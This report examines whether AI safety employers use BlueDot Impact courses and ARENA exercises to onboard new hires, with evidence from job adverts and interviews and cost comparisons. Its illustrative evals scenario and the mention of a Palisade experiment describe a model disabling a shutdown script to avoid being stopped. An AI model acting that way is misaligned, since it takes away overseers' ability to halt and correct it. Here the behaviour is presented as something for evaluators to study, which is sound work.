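# BlueDot Impact and ARENA courses as onboarding for AI safety employers

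## The two courses and the ways an employer can use them

Onboarding is what an employer does to make a new hire productive, from the accepted offer through the first months of work. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, a good part of what newcomers have to learn is the same at every employer, and two outside programmes already teach much of it. BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online discussion courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a selective five-week programme in London that also publishes its programming exercises online for anyone to use. An employer could use either one to onboard a new hire. The courses are popular, but it is much less clear how many employers use them this way.

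### Two kinds of preparation

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Someone starting work on it needs conceptual preparation, which means knowing the field's threat models (accounts of how an AI system could cause serious damage), main arguments, research directions and vocabulary. They also need engineering preparation, which means being able to build, train, probe and evaluate models in code.

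Suppose a software engineer leaves a payments company to join an evals team. Evals are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, especially dangerous or deceptive behaviour. Her first assignment is to find out whether a model resists shutdown when it still has tasks left on a list. She writes code that calls the model, gives it a command line, repeats the scenario 500 times and scores the transcripts. Most of this resembles her old job, although she has to learn new tools such as Inspect, the evals library of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The model disables the shutdown script in 40 of the runs, and her engineering experience doesn't help her explain why. The model may have been protecting its ability to act, as the threat model predicts, or it may have treated "finish the list" as the more important instruction. She can test these explanations by rewording the instructions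 and running the scenario again, but only if she knows that both are possible. A colleague who knew the AI safety arguments well but couldn't get the model running would have had no result to explain.

ARENA now has an exercise set on nearly this problem. According to *New ARENA material* (2026), learners examine an experiment by the research group Palisade in which a model took steps to avoid shutdown. They learn to check whether such behaviour is misaligned or has a more ordinary cause, such as the model's limited capability. So ARENA's exercises include some conceptual teaching.

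BlueDot Impact says that safety roles at the leading AI companies require deep technical fluency and a clear view of which problems matter, and that its 30-hour course, *Technical AI Safety*, builds both. The claim about fluency seems overstated. Participants spend the 30 hours reading, writing and talking, and a two-hour introductory course is enough background to begin. They should come away able to follow a discussion of interpretability or evals, but the format leaves little time for building anything. BlueDot Impact offers a separate 30-hour Project Sprint for that, which requires coding experience.

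At least one other organiser has treated the programmes as complements. For its two-week *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* (2025), OAISI looked for people with basic familiarity with AI safety, for example from AI Safety Fundamentals (the earlier name of BlueDot's courses), and taught them content from ARENA.

### BlueDot Impact in late 2026

BlueDot Impact runs four main courses: AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can match people across most intellectual work. Most participants take AGI Strategy and then specialise. In July 2026 BlueDot listed AGI Strategy and Frontier AI Governance at 25 hours each, and the other two at 30. By mid-November it listed a range of 25 to 40 hours, so at least one course has probably got longer.

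In each unit of BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course, participants do three hours of reading and writing, then join around eight peers on Zoom for a two-hour discussion with a facilitator whom BlueDot describes as an AI safety expert. They complete one unit a day for five days or one a week for five weeks, and the content is the same at either pace. Technical AI Safety has nearly the same format but one more unit, so it takes six days or six weeks. Both courses are free, and BlueDot runs groups across time zones, matching people by the hours they are available.

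BlueDot switched to starting new course groups every month in 2025. Its November 2026 deadlines were the 15th for governance and biosecurity, the 22nd for Technical AI Safety and the 29th for AGI Strategy.

According to BlueDot Impact's *About us* page in late November 2026, over 10,000 people had taken its courses, and the organisation had 20 staff and had raised $71 million. It planned to grow to 50 staff within a year. In its July summary, BlueDot gave figures of 5,000 people and $35 million, so figures for its size are best quoted with a date. Besides teaching, BlueDot now runs in-person programmes and makes grants. It had awarded $12.6 million by November, some of it to people changing careers.

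### ARENA in late 2026

ARENA is far smaller and far harder to get into. Its eighth edition ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026 and its ninth is set for 5 October to 6 November, both at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that houses several safety organisations and training programmes. Applicants for the ninth edition fill in a form, take a coding assessment and have an online interview (ARENA, 2026). The organisers want people who code well in Python, know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and can explain how they mean to contribute to safety.

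ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth edition. Its report gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another, but accounts fully only for the larger figure (eight of the 35 could not attend, and 27 began). On either count, fewer than one applicant in sixteen got an offer. Of the 26 who finished, twelve held or were pursuing doctorates and eight already had work or research experience in AI safety. The organisers say the programme is not entry-level.

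The first of the five weeks reviews neural networks, and participants who know the material may skip it. The second covers transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. The third covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and the fourth covers evals. Participants spend the last week on a small research project, often a replication of a published paper.

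Most days at ARENA start with a lecture, after which participants work through exercises in pairs, writing code together. At the end of the day, everyone spends about two minutes on a feedback form, and the organisers use an algorithm to match people with the partners they work with best, based on their answers. Pairs who get stuck can call a teaching assistant through Slack. The eighth edition had a head teaching assistant and three others in rotation. ARENA pays for travel, visas, housing and meals, but does not pay participants a stipend. It expected about 30 people for the ninth edition and planned to send them about eight hours of preparatory work.

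Anyone can use the exercises without applying. They are in a public GitHub repository and on a website that ARENA launched in early 2026. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026) reports five chapters as of August: six exercise sets on fundamentals, twelve on transformers and interpretability, five on reinforcement learning, five on evals, and a newer chapter called Alignment Science. The sets in that chapter take one to two days each. They come with explanations and automatic tests, so people working alone can check their code. The website also has a planner that turns a learner's preferences into a weekly and daily timetable, and ARENA runs a Slack group for people studying on their own.

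### Where the courses came from

BlueDot's courses grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge. An informal group there met to discuss technical AI safety papers, but newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not come back, while experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas, a problem familiar to fast-growing teams. Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, wrote a curriculum for newcomers to work through first. It spent several weeks on why advanced AI might be dangerous, then covered proposed technical remedies. The organisers ran it online from 2021 in small groups with a facilitator, and by the end of that year a single round had about 150 participants. In *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, Bernardi recalls that he began running the courses in 2021 alongside his own research, but demand soon left him no time for the research. He and his co-founders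 set up BlueDot Impact in August 2022 with a philanthropic seed grant. The early version was slower than today's. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* offered eight weeks of reading and discussion in early 2023, followed by a four-week project, at around four hours a week so that people could fit it alongside a job.

ARENA is based partly on a bootcamp that an employer ran. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, organised the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) with Lightcone Infrastructure in January 2022. Habryka and Buck (2021), in *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, promised three weeks of intense learning under engineers from alignment organisations. Redwood hired three of the 28 participants and ran MLAB again that summer. ARENA also draws on Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum, a self-study course of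 papers and exercises on topics relevant to aligning language models. McDougall and O'Rourke (2023), in *ARENA 2.0*, say that they combined MLAB and Hilton's course with feedback from ARENA's first edition. Their reason was that a lack of hands-on engineering experience was keeping people out of AI safety careers, and university courses lagged well behind current practice.

MLAB put engineering skills ahead of alignment theory at the start, and some participants were surprised to find so little about alignment in the main curriculum. The organisers replied in *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (Buck and Nadeau, 2022) that alignment research on machine learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people might as well study the systems first and apply the knowledge to alignment later. That order is reasonable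 for someone with months ahead and a mentor to choose the projects. It suits the engineer with the shutdown test less well, because she has to interpret a result in her first weeks. ARENA gave alignment theory somewhat more weight than MLAB did. By 2023 one of its three stated goals was to help participants form their own views of the competing research agendas, and it held reading groups and talks to do this.

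### Four uses

An employer can use a course as a signal in hiring. BlueDot gives people who complete AGI Strategy a digital certificate to show employers, and its staff look out for promising participants and introduce them to hiring managers. It also advertises that hiring managers at all the major AI companies recruit from its community. A certificate is evidence that an applicant is interested and finishes things. A place at ARENA is better evidence of skill, because the applicant has passed a coding test and an interview in competition with several hundred others. McDougall and O'Rourke report that OpenAI and Anthropic both got in touch straight after the 2023 programme to ask which participants had stood out. All of this happens before a job offer, so it is part of recruitment rather than onboarding.

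The time between accepting an offer and starting work is a good time to take a course. Someone working out a notice period could take BlueDot's AGI Strategy course on five evenings over five weeks, with reading in between, or clear a single week for it. BlueDot reviews applications, so an employer cannot promise a place. ARENA is much harder to time. Applications closed eleven weeks before the eighth edition began and twelve weeks before the ninth, so a new hire would normally have to apply before knowing about the job. Even so, six of the 26 people who finished the eighth edition had confirmed full-time safety jobs before it began, with start dates within four months of its end. Anyone who cannot get a place can use ARENA's online exercises at any time.

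A third possibility is to assign the course as paid work in a new hire's first weeks. BlueDot's intensive version takes five hours a day, which leaves part of each working day for meeting colleagues and setting up accounts. The part-time version takes five hours a week and could run beside a first project. Attending ARENA would take a new hire away to London for four or five weeks, and ARENA might not offer them a place. Assigning a few of its exercise sets looks more practical. The engineer on the evals team could do the evals chapter and the set on shutdown resistance, and leave most of the reinforcement learning for later.

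Finally, an employer can run the materials in-house with its own staff as teachers. In *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, Landes (2026) says that workplace groups may use and adapt the curricula, and use the facilitator guides, without asking, so long as they credit BlueDot and do not present the course as BlueDot's own. Companies that want to run a course internally, or want BlueDot to run one for them, should write first, though BlueDot typically does not do this, with possible exceptions for especially valuable cases. The page does not draw a sharp line between a workplace group and a company course, so a careful employer would email first. Other training programmes have already reused ARENA's exercises. ML4Good asked to use parts of them in 2023, and the Oxford bootcamp drew on them in 2025. The exercises are on GitHub, but an employer would have to provide its own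 teaching assistants to help pairs who get stuck.

A course counts as onboarding only if the employer asked the new hire to take it, gave paid time for it, or taught the material itself. Hiring someone who has already taken the course does not count, because that person may have taken it years earlier for private reasons, and the employer may never have heard of it. BlueDot lists well-known organisations where its alumni work, but this does not show that those organisations use the courses. BlueDot says that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well and that more than 10,000 have taken its courses, so a safety employer of any size would probably have some graduates on its staff even if it had never considered the courses. Among ARENA's participants, the six who arrived with job offers come closest to an example of onboarding, but their offers alone do not show whether any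 of their employers had a part in the decision to attend.

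## What employers are on record as doing

General web searches turn up no AI safety employer that requires new hires to take BlueDot or ARENA courses, or that says it gives them paid time to do so. The public evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that the field's employers rely on these courses. Some employers may still require or support them, since onboarding plans are mostly internal documents. A thorough search of each employer might find an example, especially at the AI developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the research nonprofits METR and FAR.AI, the funder Coefficient Giving and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours.

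Most of that evidence is weaker. An employer that asks about a course in an advert or application form has heard of it and gives it some weight, but only in deciding whom to hire. A provider that describes what employers want has a reason to make its own course look useful. The most common evidence, and the weakest, is that an employer has alumni on its staff. BlueDot Impact lists 25 organisations where its alumni work, including all seven of the employers just named, as well as UK AISI, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (covertly pursuing aims of their own). On the job board Impactpool, BlueDot Impact claims that hundreds of its graduates work at Anthropic, DeepMind and UK AISI. On its course page, it claims only that hundreds are now "working on making AI go well" across all organisations, which is much easier to believe.

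Several graduates quoted in BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Operations Bootcamp* describe a course as a way into a job. Matthew Bradbury, formerly an economist, says it helped him move to the UK Government's AI Directorate, and Constantin Weisser of the start-up Haize Labs says it supported his successful application to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. None of them mentions an employer asking them to take a course. BlueDot also has an endorsement from Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind and calls the course "one of the best low commitment ways to learn about AGI Safety". His opinion counts for more than most because he runs a team, but he is recommending the course to the public and doesn't say that people who join his team take it.

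### Courses as a signal in hiring

The clearest case of an employer asking about BlueDot is an application form from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. The form, *Program Manager*, was online in November 2025 and was for a full-time, on-site job. Its "AI Risks Education" section has six boxes that applicants can tick. One is for having taken part in BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals or AI Governance course. The others are for a university course on machine learning; study of machine learning outside university; another course on AI safety, ethics or societal impacts; research on those subjects; and reading about catastrophic risks from AI, such as *Superintelligence* or *Human Compatible*. Applicants who tick none can describe their experience in their own words.

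BlueDot's course is one of several acceptable backgrounds, on a par with having read a book. The tick-boxes on the form aren't marked as compulsory, but the next question is. It asks applicants to pick a topic related to AI's risks or effects on society and describe in detail how they learned about it and which resources helped most. The Center seems to care more about whether applicants can teach themselves the subject than about where they studied it.

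Applicants must also explain on the form how they would design and launch an online course, and describe one of the steps in detail. Someone who had taken BlueDot's course would have a useful example to draw on. BlueDot sought similar experience in its 2024 advert, *AI Safety Specialist*. The specialist would redesign the alignment course, and one of six signs of a good fit was having taken or facilitated an AI Safety Fundamentals course and having opinions on how to improve it. Both employers were asking about the course while hiring someone who might have to build one, which is different from a research team wanting its engineers to know the material. BlueDot's specialist would later build partnerships with AI companies and government departments to design more advanced courses. This could have produced something close to employer training, but the advert gives only the plan.

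The research employers' adverts are less specific. Redwood Research asks for a deep interest in AI safety and, for technical roles, experience with machine learning and software engineering. ARENA could help an applicant show both, but Redwood doesn't ask for it, and it directs people who want a fellowship to MATS and to Astra, which is run by the research centre Constellation. Apollo Research advertised for research scientists, evals engineers and software engineers around the start of 2026 without mentioning either course. For non-technical roles, UK AISI asks for a CV and holds two to four interviews, sometimes with a presentation or a take-home task. It advises candidates to prepare to discuss their past work and how they would approach problems in the role.

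In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about how they judge candidates. They put the most trust in having worked directly with the candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, and learned more from this than from credentials, interviews or even publications. A BlueDot certificate is a credential, so it doesn't help much with employers who think this way, which may be why more of them don't ask for one.

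ARENA can offer something closer to what these managers want, because employers' staff meet its participants. Speakers at the eighth edition included Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, Jordan Taylor of UK AISI and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who also gave a careers talk. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA and was one of its teaching assistants, works at Google DeepMind. Several participants told ARENA that the evening talks were among the best ways to learn how different organisations do safety work and hire. An afternoon's visit still falls far short of working with someone. These employers are on record as lending staff to ARENA, and they probably benefit from this in recruitment.

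### Taking ARENA with a job already in hand

Six people came to ARENA's eighth edition with full-time safety jobs already confirmed. Some may have been using the gap before their start date to prepare, but ARENA doesn't report whether any employer suggested the programme, paid for anything or agreed to a later start date so that someone could attend.

The timing doesn't show whether employers advised participants to apply, either. Applications closed on 8 March 2026, ARENA announced its decisions on 15 April and the programme started on 25 May. Someone who accepted a job in January could have applied on a new manager's advice, but someone who got an offer in May had already applied by then. ARENA says only that the offers came before the start, which is true in both cases. ARENA also covers travel and housing, so an employer could have approved of someone attending without paying anything,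 and there would be no payment to report.

Some of the eight participants who came from AI safety work or fellowships may also have been taking the course as staff training. ARENA says part of the intake was people already working on safety who wanted to deepen their machine learning skills. But the eight include independent researchers and people who had just finished another programme, so it isn't clear how many had an employer.

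Eight of the 28 participants in ARENA's fifth edition, in 2025, finished with confirmed offers to start or continue full-time work in technical AI safety, mostly as research scientists or doctoral students. Most had held the offers since before the programme, and ARENA says they came largely because the content would help them do those jobs better. This is the best available evidence that people use ARENA to prepare for a particular job. However, they seem to have made their own decision to attend, and some were going to universities rather than safety employers. ARENA surveys all participants before the first day, so it could find out how often employers are involved by adding a question about whether an employer had asked them to come.

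Coefficient Giving, one of the employers named at the start, funded ARENA's eighth edition as philanthropy to support the field. This funding is unrelated to how it trains its own staff.

### The first weeks at work

When employers publish anything about a new hire's first weeks, it is mostly about their own work rather than outside courses. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, described how it would assign tasks to new engineers in an old job advert, *Engineering Lead*, written when its engineering team had three people. An engineer with plenty of context could get a single high-level instruction, while a newcomer would get smaller tasks with clear descriptions and hints about good ways to implement them. Someone who knows the project has to write those hints, which takes up experienced people's time, but the newcomer learns METR's code while doing useful work on it.

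The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks mainly for people with a strong theoretical background. Most of its team members join as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks, before any permanent appointment. ARC says this is to make sure that both sides are a good fit, and it sets a significantly higher bar for people who want to skip the visit. Visitors presumably learn a good deal about ARC's research during that time, so an introductory course may not have much left to teach them by the time a permanent job starts.

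Apollo Research is the employer one would most expect to use these courses, because it is growing fast and runs evals, which ARENA teaches. It has also shared a building in London with BlueDot, and ARENA holds its programme there. In its advert for *People Ops, Associate/Senior Associate (Expression of Interest)*, a role starting in the third quarter of 2026, Apollo says it has about 35 people and aims to grow by at least 50%, which would mean 17 or 18 newcomers. The job includes "creating the best onboarding experience", so Apollo was still working on its onboarding. The advert doesn't mention BlueDot or ARENA. It offers a $1,000 development budget, but a new hire would need time rather than money to take a free course.

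Apollo also tells prospective evals engineers that they will run evaluation campaigns every couple of weeks on models from the major AI companies, and will develop an intuition for how those models behave that almost nobody else has. A new engineer can learn to write an eval at ARENA, but developing that intuition takes many rounds of Apollo's own work.

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues, reports that MATS, a training programme, at one point required its scholars to read BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and attend discussion groups. These scholars were trainees, not employees. They valued the compulsory reading and discussions less than a similar reading list that MATS later offered as an option. The organisers concluded that compulsory sessions take away research time and that scholars know best what they need.

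The comparison is rough. People who choose to do a reading expect to like it, so they would probably rate it higher even if everyone learned the same amount. MATS scholars also arrive with a project and a mentor, and every discussion group takes an afternoon away from their research. A new employee who is still waiting for accounts and a first assignment would miss less work. Even so, if an employer puts every new hire through a full BlueDot course, some will probably resent it, particularly those who already know the arguments.

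### Employers that taught the material themselves

Redwood Research went furthest in teaching the material by building MLAB, a bootcamp that ARENA's curriculum drew on. According to Habryka and Buck's announcement, the organisers wanted the first edition to include a mix of students, young professionals and people with a track record in alignment who wanted to brush up on machine learning. An alignment organisation could therefore, in principle, have sent its staff.

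Besides the three participants it hired from that edition, Redwood Research made an offer to a fourth, who took a job outside alignment. It also hired three of the teaching assistants. Redwood says about two thirds of the 28 participants in the three-week course were students who weren't available for immediate employment, which leaves nine or ten who were. If all four offers went to those nine or ten, Redwood tried to hire around 40% of them.

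Redwood paid the teaching assistants for the second edition and expected them either to know the material already or to have a free month beforehand to study it. It advertised the job partly as a way for people with more background to connect with Redwood. Assistants who spend weeks helping others debug their code show an employer a lot about their technical knowledge and patience. Hiring managers in the 2025 interviews said they trusted this kind of direct working experience most.

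MLAB was a recruitment programme that also trained people. The three participants whom Redwood hired learned from their future employer and probably needed less teaching when they started. But nobody had offered them a job at the time, and most participants never worked for Redwood. Redwood seems to have seen MLAB the same way. An old job-board listing shows that Redwood had a "Recruiting and MLAB Lead", responsible for both its recruiting strategy and programmes that find and develop good candidates. Recruiting and training also overlap in individual careers. FAR.AI's staff profile *Chris MacLeod* describes an engineer who developed MLAB's curriculum at Redwood and whose contract work for FAR.AI was mainly technical recruiting.

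According to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Wallich, who now works at Constellation, and a colleague at UK AISI developed a training course that has reached more than 400 civil servants. GovInsider mentions it as part of a wider effort to give officials a basic understanding of what the most advanced AI systems can do. So at least one safety employer had staff who could write and teach their own introductory course, though the students were civil servants in general, not the institute's new researchers.

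### What team leads say new hires lack

Two rounds of interviews by MATS give some idea of what employers would want a course to teach. For the 2024 study, yams and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours, with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and policy experts. They sorted talent into three types. Connectors come up with new research directions, iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results, and amplifiers manage people and projects. Safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted experienced iterators, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers.

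Engineering was a serious worry at the large companies, where almost every role needed very strong software skills. Interviewees thought many developers would struggle if dropped into such a big codebase. The study estimated that an iterator hired from outside AI safety can need six months or more of further training. ARENA lasts five weeks, less than a fifth of that. The study suggests AI Safety Fundamentals or ARENA only to amplifiers, as a way to learn about the field, and gives no examples of employers assigning either course.

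A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disputed the ranking in a comment, saying that the team's most important opening at the time was for managers with research or engineering experience, because a lack of managers was likely to limit its growth. The commenter also thought the study undervalued research engineers, without whom one of the team's main papers would have been impossible. ARENA might help prepare someone for the engineering job, but neither programme trains managers.

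By late 2025 the list of gaps had changed somewhat. The 23 people MATS interviewed still considered bootcamp-style machine learning training important. They also wanted people who could navigate a large production codebase, understand existing infrastructure quickly, coordinate across teams, and judge how much care a piece of code needs given how long it has to last. They considered research taste the most essential quality and the hardest to teach. It means spotting promising directions, choosing projects of a sensible size, and setting priorities without constant guidance.

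Working in a codebase that hundreds of people have built over years is very different from doing exercises with tests that show when an answer is right. One suggestion in the MATS report was to give trainees shared computing clusters and large codebases, and have them submit changes as they would in a job. AI coding tools make this kind of practice more urgent. Interviewees said senior engineers notice and correct badly designed code written by AI agents, while junior engineers often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. ARENA's participants seem to have noticed the same need, since agentic coding was among the topics they most often asked ARENA to add after the eighth edition.

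The conceptual preparation in BlueDot's courses is close to a different item on the list, the report's recommendation that researchers get a broad view of the field. That includes knowing which threat models are plausible, which research agendas address them and what those agendas assume. The courses fit governance roles less well. Interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't know how government works, for instance which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. A course can explain some of that, but interviewees thought that much of the rest, such as political timing and building relationships across party lines, has to be learned inside government rather than from reading.

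These findings deserve some caution. MATS describes the 2025 report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and did fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. MATS also runs a fellowship, and it concluded that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. A newer study, *New talent is coming to AI safety*, does little to offset these limits, because 18 of its 25 interviews were with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven were with organisation leaders and talent practitioners.

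The MATS interviews suggest why employers might want help with training. Organisations told MATS that they were short of senior people, and that each senior person could mentor only a limited number of juniors before supervision got worse. Many therefore hired only people who needed very little supervision. An outside course could do some of the general teaching, giving senior staff more time to teach research taste and the codebase, which newcomers can hardly learn from anyone else.

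## The cost of teaching in-house, sending hires out or borrowing the materials

An employer that teaches new hires general AI safety skills is paying for training they can use in their next job. Economists' standard account of who should bear that cost helps explain why philanthropy pays for most of the teaching in this field.

### Who pays for general training

General training is useful at many employers, while firm-specific training is useful only at the employer that provides it. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, gives the example of a machinist trained in the army whose skills are also valuable to steel and aircraft firms. Learning to write evals is similarly general, since several AI safety employers could use that skill. Learning how one lab organizes its internal code is firm-specific.

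Becker counts the trainee's time and effort as a cost, along with other people's teaching and any equipment and materials, because all of these could have gone into producing something straight away. He relates this cost to wages with an equation:

MP + G = W + C

MP is what the trainee could have produced by working for the whole training period. W is her wage for that period, and C is the full cost of the training. G is the employer's return, the present value of the amount by which her output exceeds her wages in all later periods.

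In a competitive labour market, G is zero for general training. If a course makes the engineer worth $20,000 a year more to every safety employer, her own employer has to raise her pay by $20,000 or lose her. The equation then reduces to W = MP − C, so she pays for the course herself by accepting lower wages while she learns. Suppose she could produce $150,000 of work in her first year and the training costs $12,000. Her employer would pay her $138,000. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002), summarising Becker, explains that employers are willing to pay for firm-specific training because workers can't transfer it to another firm.

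ARENA fits this prediction quite well. Philanthropy pays for the teaching, travel and housing, participants give up several weeks' earnings because there is no stipend, and employers aren't known to pay anything. ARENA has argued that its marginal cost per participant is low, since it covers only travel and accommodation for four or five weeks. That describes its own budget fairly but leaves out participants' lost earnings, which are probably the largest cost for an experienced engineer. Philanthropy sometimes covers those too, as with BlueDot Impact's career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people leaving a job to move into the field.

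Funders also have a better reason to pay for training than any single employer. An employer loses its investment when someone it trained moves to another safety organisation, but a funder who cares about the whole field does not. Such a funder worries instead that people will leave AI safety altogether. ARENA selects participants partly on how likely they are to pursue safety rather than general AI development, and acknowledges that the skills it teaches apply to both.

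Employers do sometimes pay for general training. In *Beyond Becker*, Acemoglu and Pischke (1998) survey theories that explain this by imperfections in the labour market. In *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, they set out one mechanism, in which labour market frictions compress wages, so that training raises a worker's output by more than her pay. Suppose the course still makes the engineer worth $20,000 a year more, but her best outside offer rises by only $12,000. Her employer can keep up to $8,000 for each year she stays, and at that rate recovers the $12,000 cost of training in 18 months. G is now positive, even though the skill is just as general as before.

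An employer also knows how good its own staff are, while rivals have to guess. *Why Do Firms Train?*, by Acemoglu and Pischke, shows that this gives the employer some power over pay after the training, and therefore a reason to provide it. Safety employers probably have less of this advantage than most, because the hiring managers whom MATS interviewed rely heavily on trusted colleagues who have worked with a candidate, so rivals can find out who the good engineers are. In the same model, employers can end up with high turnover, little power over pay and little training, or with low turnover and more training. Safety employers compete for the same few experienced people, which suggests the first outcome, but this is only a guess without figures on how often their staff leave.

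*The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* adds that employers who can provide firm-specific training have more reason to pay for general training too. This seems plausible in AI safety. An engineer has to know roughly how evals work before she can learn one employer's evals system, so the employer may pay for the general training to start the specific training sooner.

These are reasons to give a new hire paid time for a general course, but much weaker reasons to write one, because philanthropic funders already pay for something close to it. Even if the course has no fee, the employer pays the new hire's salary while they take it.

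### When writing a course pays for itself

An employer that writes its own course pays a fixed cost each year, F, for writing it and keeping it up to date, however many people take it. It also pays an amount *a* for each hire, which covers the hire's learning time and a mentor's time. An employer that relies on outside courses has no fixed cost. It pays an amount *b* for each hire, which covers the hours spent on the course and the hours that the hire and a mentor then spend on whatever the course left out. With *n* hires a year:

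In-house cost = F + *n* × *a*

Outside cost = *n* × *b*

The two costs are equal when *n* = F ÷ (*b* − *a*). Writing a course is cheaper above that number of hires. If *b* is no larger than *a*, writing a course never pays for itself.

A course written in-house can save the hire time by skipping topics the team doesn't need and using the team's own code in its examples. But it takes up the employer's staff, while BlueDot supplies a facilitator for free, so it isn't obvious which option takes less time overall.

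Every input in this example is an assumption, and costs are in US dollars. An hour of a new hire's time costs $75 and an hour of a mentor's costs $150. Writing the course takes 320 hours of a mentor's time, or 160 hours a year over the two years before it needs rewriting. Upkeep takes another 80 hours a year, which brings the total to 240 hours a year and makes F $36,000. In-house, each hire spends 60 hours learning and uses 10 hours of a mentor's time, at a cost of $6,000 per hire. On the outside route, each hire spends 70 hours on courses (BlueDot's 30-hour technical course and 40 hours of selected ARENA exercises) and another 20 hours filling the gaps, with five hours of a mentor's help, at a cost of $7,500 per hire.

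Writing a course therefore saves $1,500 per hire and breaks even at 24 hires a year. A nonprofit that hires four people would spend $60,000 on its own course or $30,000 on sending them out. A lab that hires forty would spend $276,000 on its own course or $300,000 on sending them out, so its own course would save it 8%.

The nonprofit's result is hard to overturn, because its own course would have to save $9,000 per hire to break even with four hires. That equals 120 hours of a hire's time, but the outside courses and the gap-filling together take only 90 hours.

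The lab's saving is much more sensitive to the assumptions. If the course needs rewriting every year, F rises to $60,000 and the break-even point to 40 hires, so the lab saves nothing. Doubling the writing time has the same effect. The estimate of 320 hours may well be too low, because it allows a little over five hours of writing for each hour of learning, and exercises like ARENA's need working code and automatic tests. If each hire takes 15 hours of a mentor's time rather than 10, the break-even point is 48 hires. At 20 hours, the in-house course saves nothing per hire and never recovers its fixed cost.

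The cost of a mentor's hour matters even more. Becker defines this cost as the value of what the mentor would otherwise have produced, which can be well above the mentor's salary. Organisations told MATS that their shortage was of senior people, so a mentor's time is probably worth more than $150 an hour. At $300, the break-even point is 96 hires a year.

Attending ARENA in person costs an employer more than any of these routes. ARENA pays for travel, housing and meals, but five weeks at 40 hours a week comes to $15,000 of paid time, or $12,000 if the hire skips the optional first week. The hire would get far more practice for that money, including a week on a research project.

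### Places an employer cannot reserve

ARENA's eighth edition drew 571 applicants. At the average acceptance rate, four applicants from a nonprofit would have had about a one-in-five chance of getting at least one offer between them. New hires at a safety employer are probably stronger than the average applicant, so their chances would be better, but an employer could hardly rely on them getting in. A lab with forty hires could not have sent them all to the ninth edition, for which ARENA expected to accept only about 30 people.

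The dates are also fixed. ARENA's three editions in 2026 started on 5 January, 25 May and 5 October. According to ARENA, the deadline for the January edition was 18 October 2025, so an employer that missed it by a day would have waited 31 weeks for the next start. ARENA also expects people to attend the whole programme apart from the first week, so an engineer joining an evals team couldn't go to London for the evals week alone.

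Timing is much less of a problem with BlueDot, which starts new groups every month, but BlueDot chooses who gets in. People who have facilitated for BlueDot before or know the field very well can ask to run an official group in their own area, and BlueDot pays them its usual facilitator rate. But every participant still has to apply through BlueDot's standard process, and the group doesn't go ahead if too few qualify. An employer that offered one of its own staff as facilitator could still have half its new hires rejected.

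Official participants also get career support and access to BlueDot's Slack community, which BlueDot says other employers recruit from. This helps people looking for work, but an employer paying for a hire's time on the course may be less keen, since rivals can find the hire more easily.

### Borrowing the materials

An employer can avoid both writing its own material and going through an admissions process by teaching someone else's course. BlueDot Impact lets workplace groups use its reading lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents without asking, as long as they give credit. The materials come without a warranty, so the employer has to check them for errors itself.

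Many of the readings BlueDot links to belong to other people. An employer can send new hires the links, but might need the owners' permission to copy or translate the readings. Almost all of BlueDot's course software is on GitHub, along with its documentation, and its session plans for training facilitators are online. BlueDot doesn't host the software for other groups or train their facilitators. Participants in an independent version don't get a BlueDot certificate, but that matters little to someone who already has the job.

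BlueDot asks organisers to report how many people finished, what went wrong and whether any participants stood out. A student society would have good reason to name its strongest participants. An employer might prefer not to name its best new staff, and BlueDot's wording doesn't require it to.

These permissive terms seem to cover a few colleagues working through the curriculum over lunch, but a lab that requires all forty hires to take it should probably email BlueDot first.

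Borrowing changes the sums a good deal, because the fixed cost shrinks to choosing and adapting material. Suppose that takes 40 hours of a mentor's time a year, and that each hire spends 65 hours learning rather than 60 because the material fits the job less closely. Mentors spend 10 hours on each hire, as they would with an in-house course. With the same hourly costs as before, and every input still an assumption, the three routes compare as follows:

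| Route | Fixed cost per year | Cost per hire | Four hires | Forty hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a course | $36,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 | $276,000 |
| Use outside courses | None | $7,500 | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| Borrow and adapt materials | $6,000 | $6,375 | $31,500 | $261,000 |

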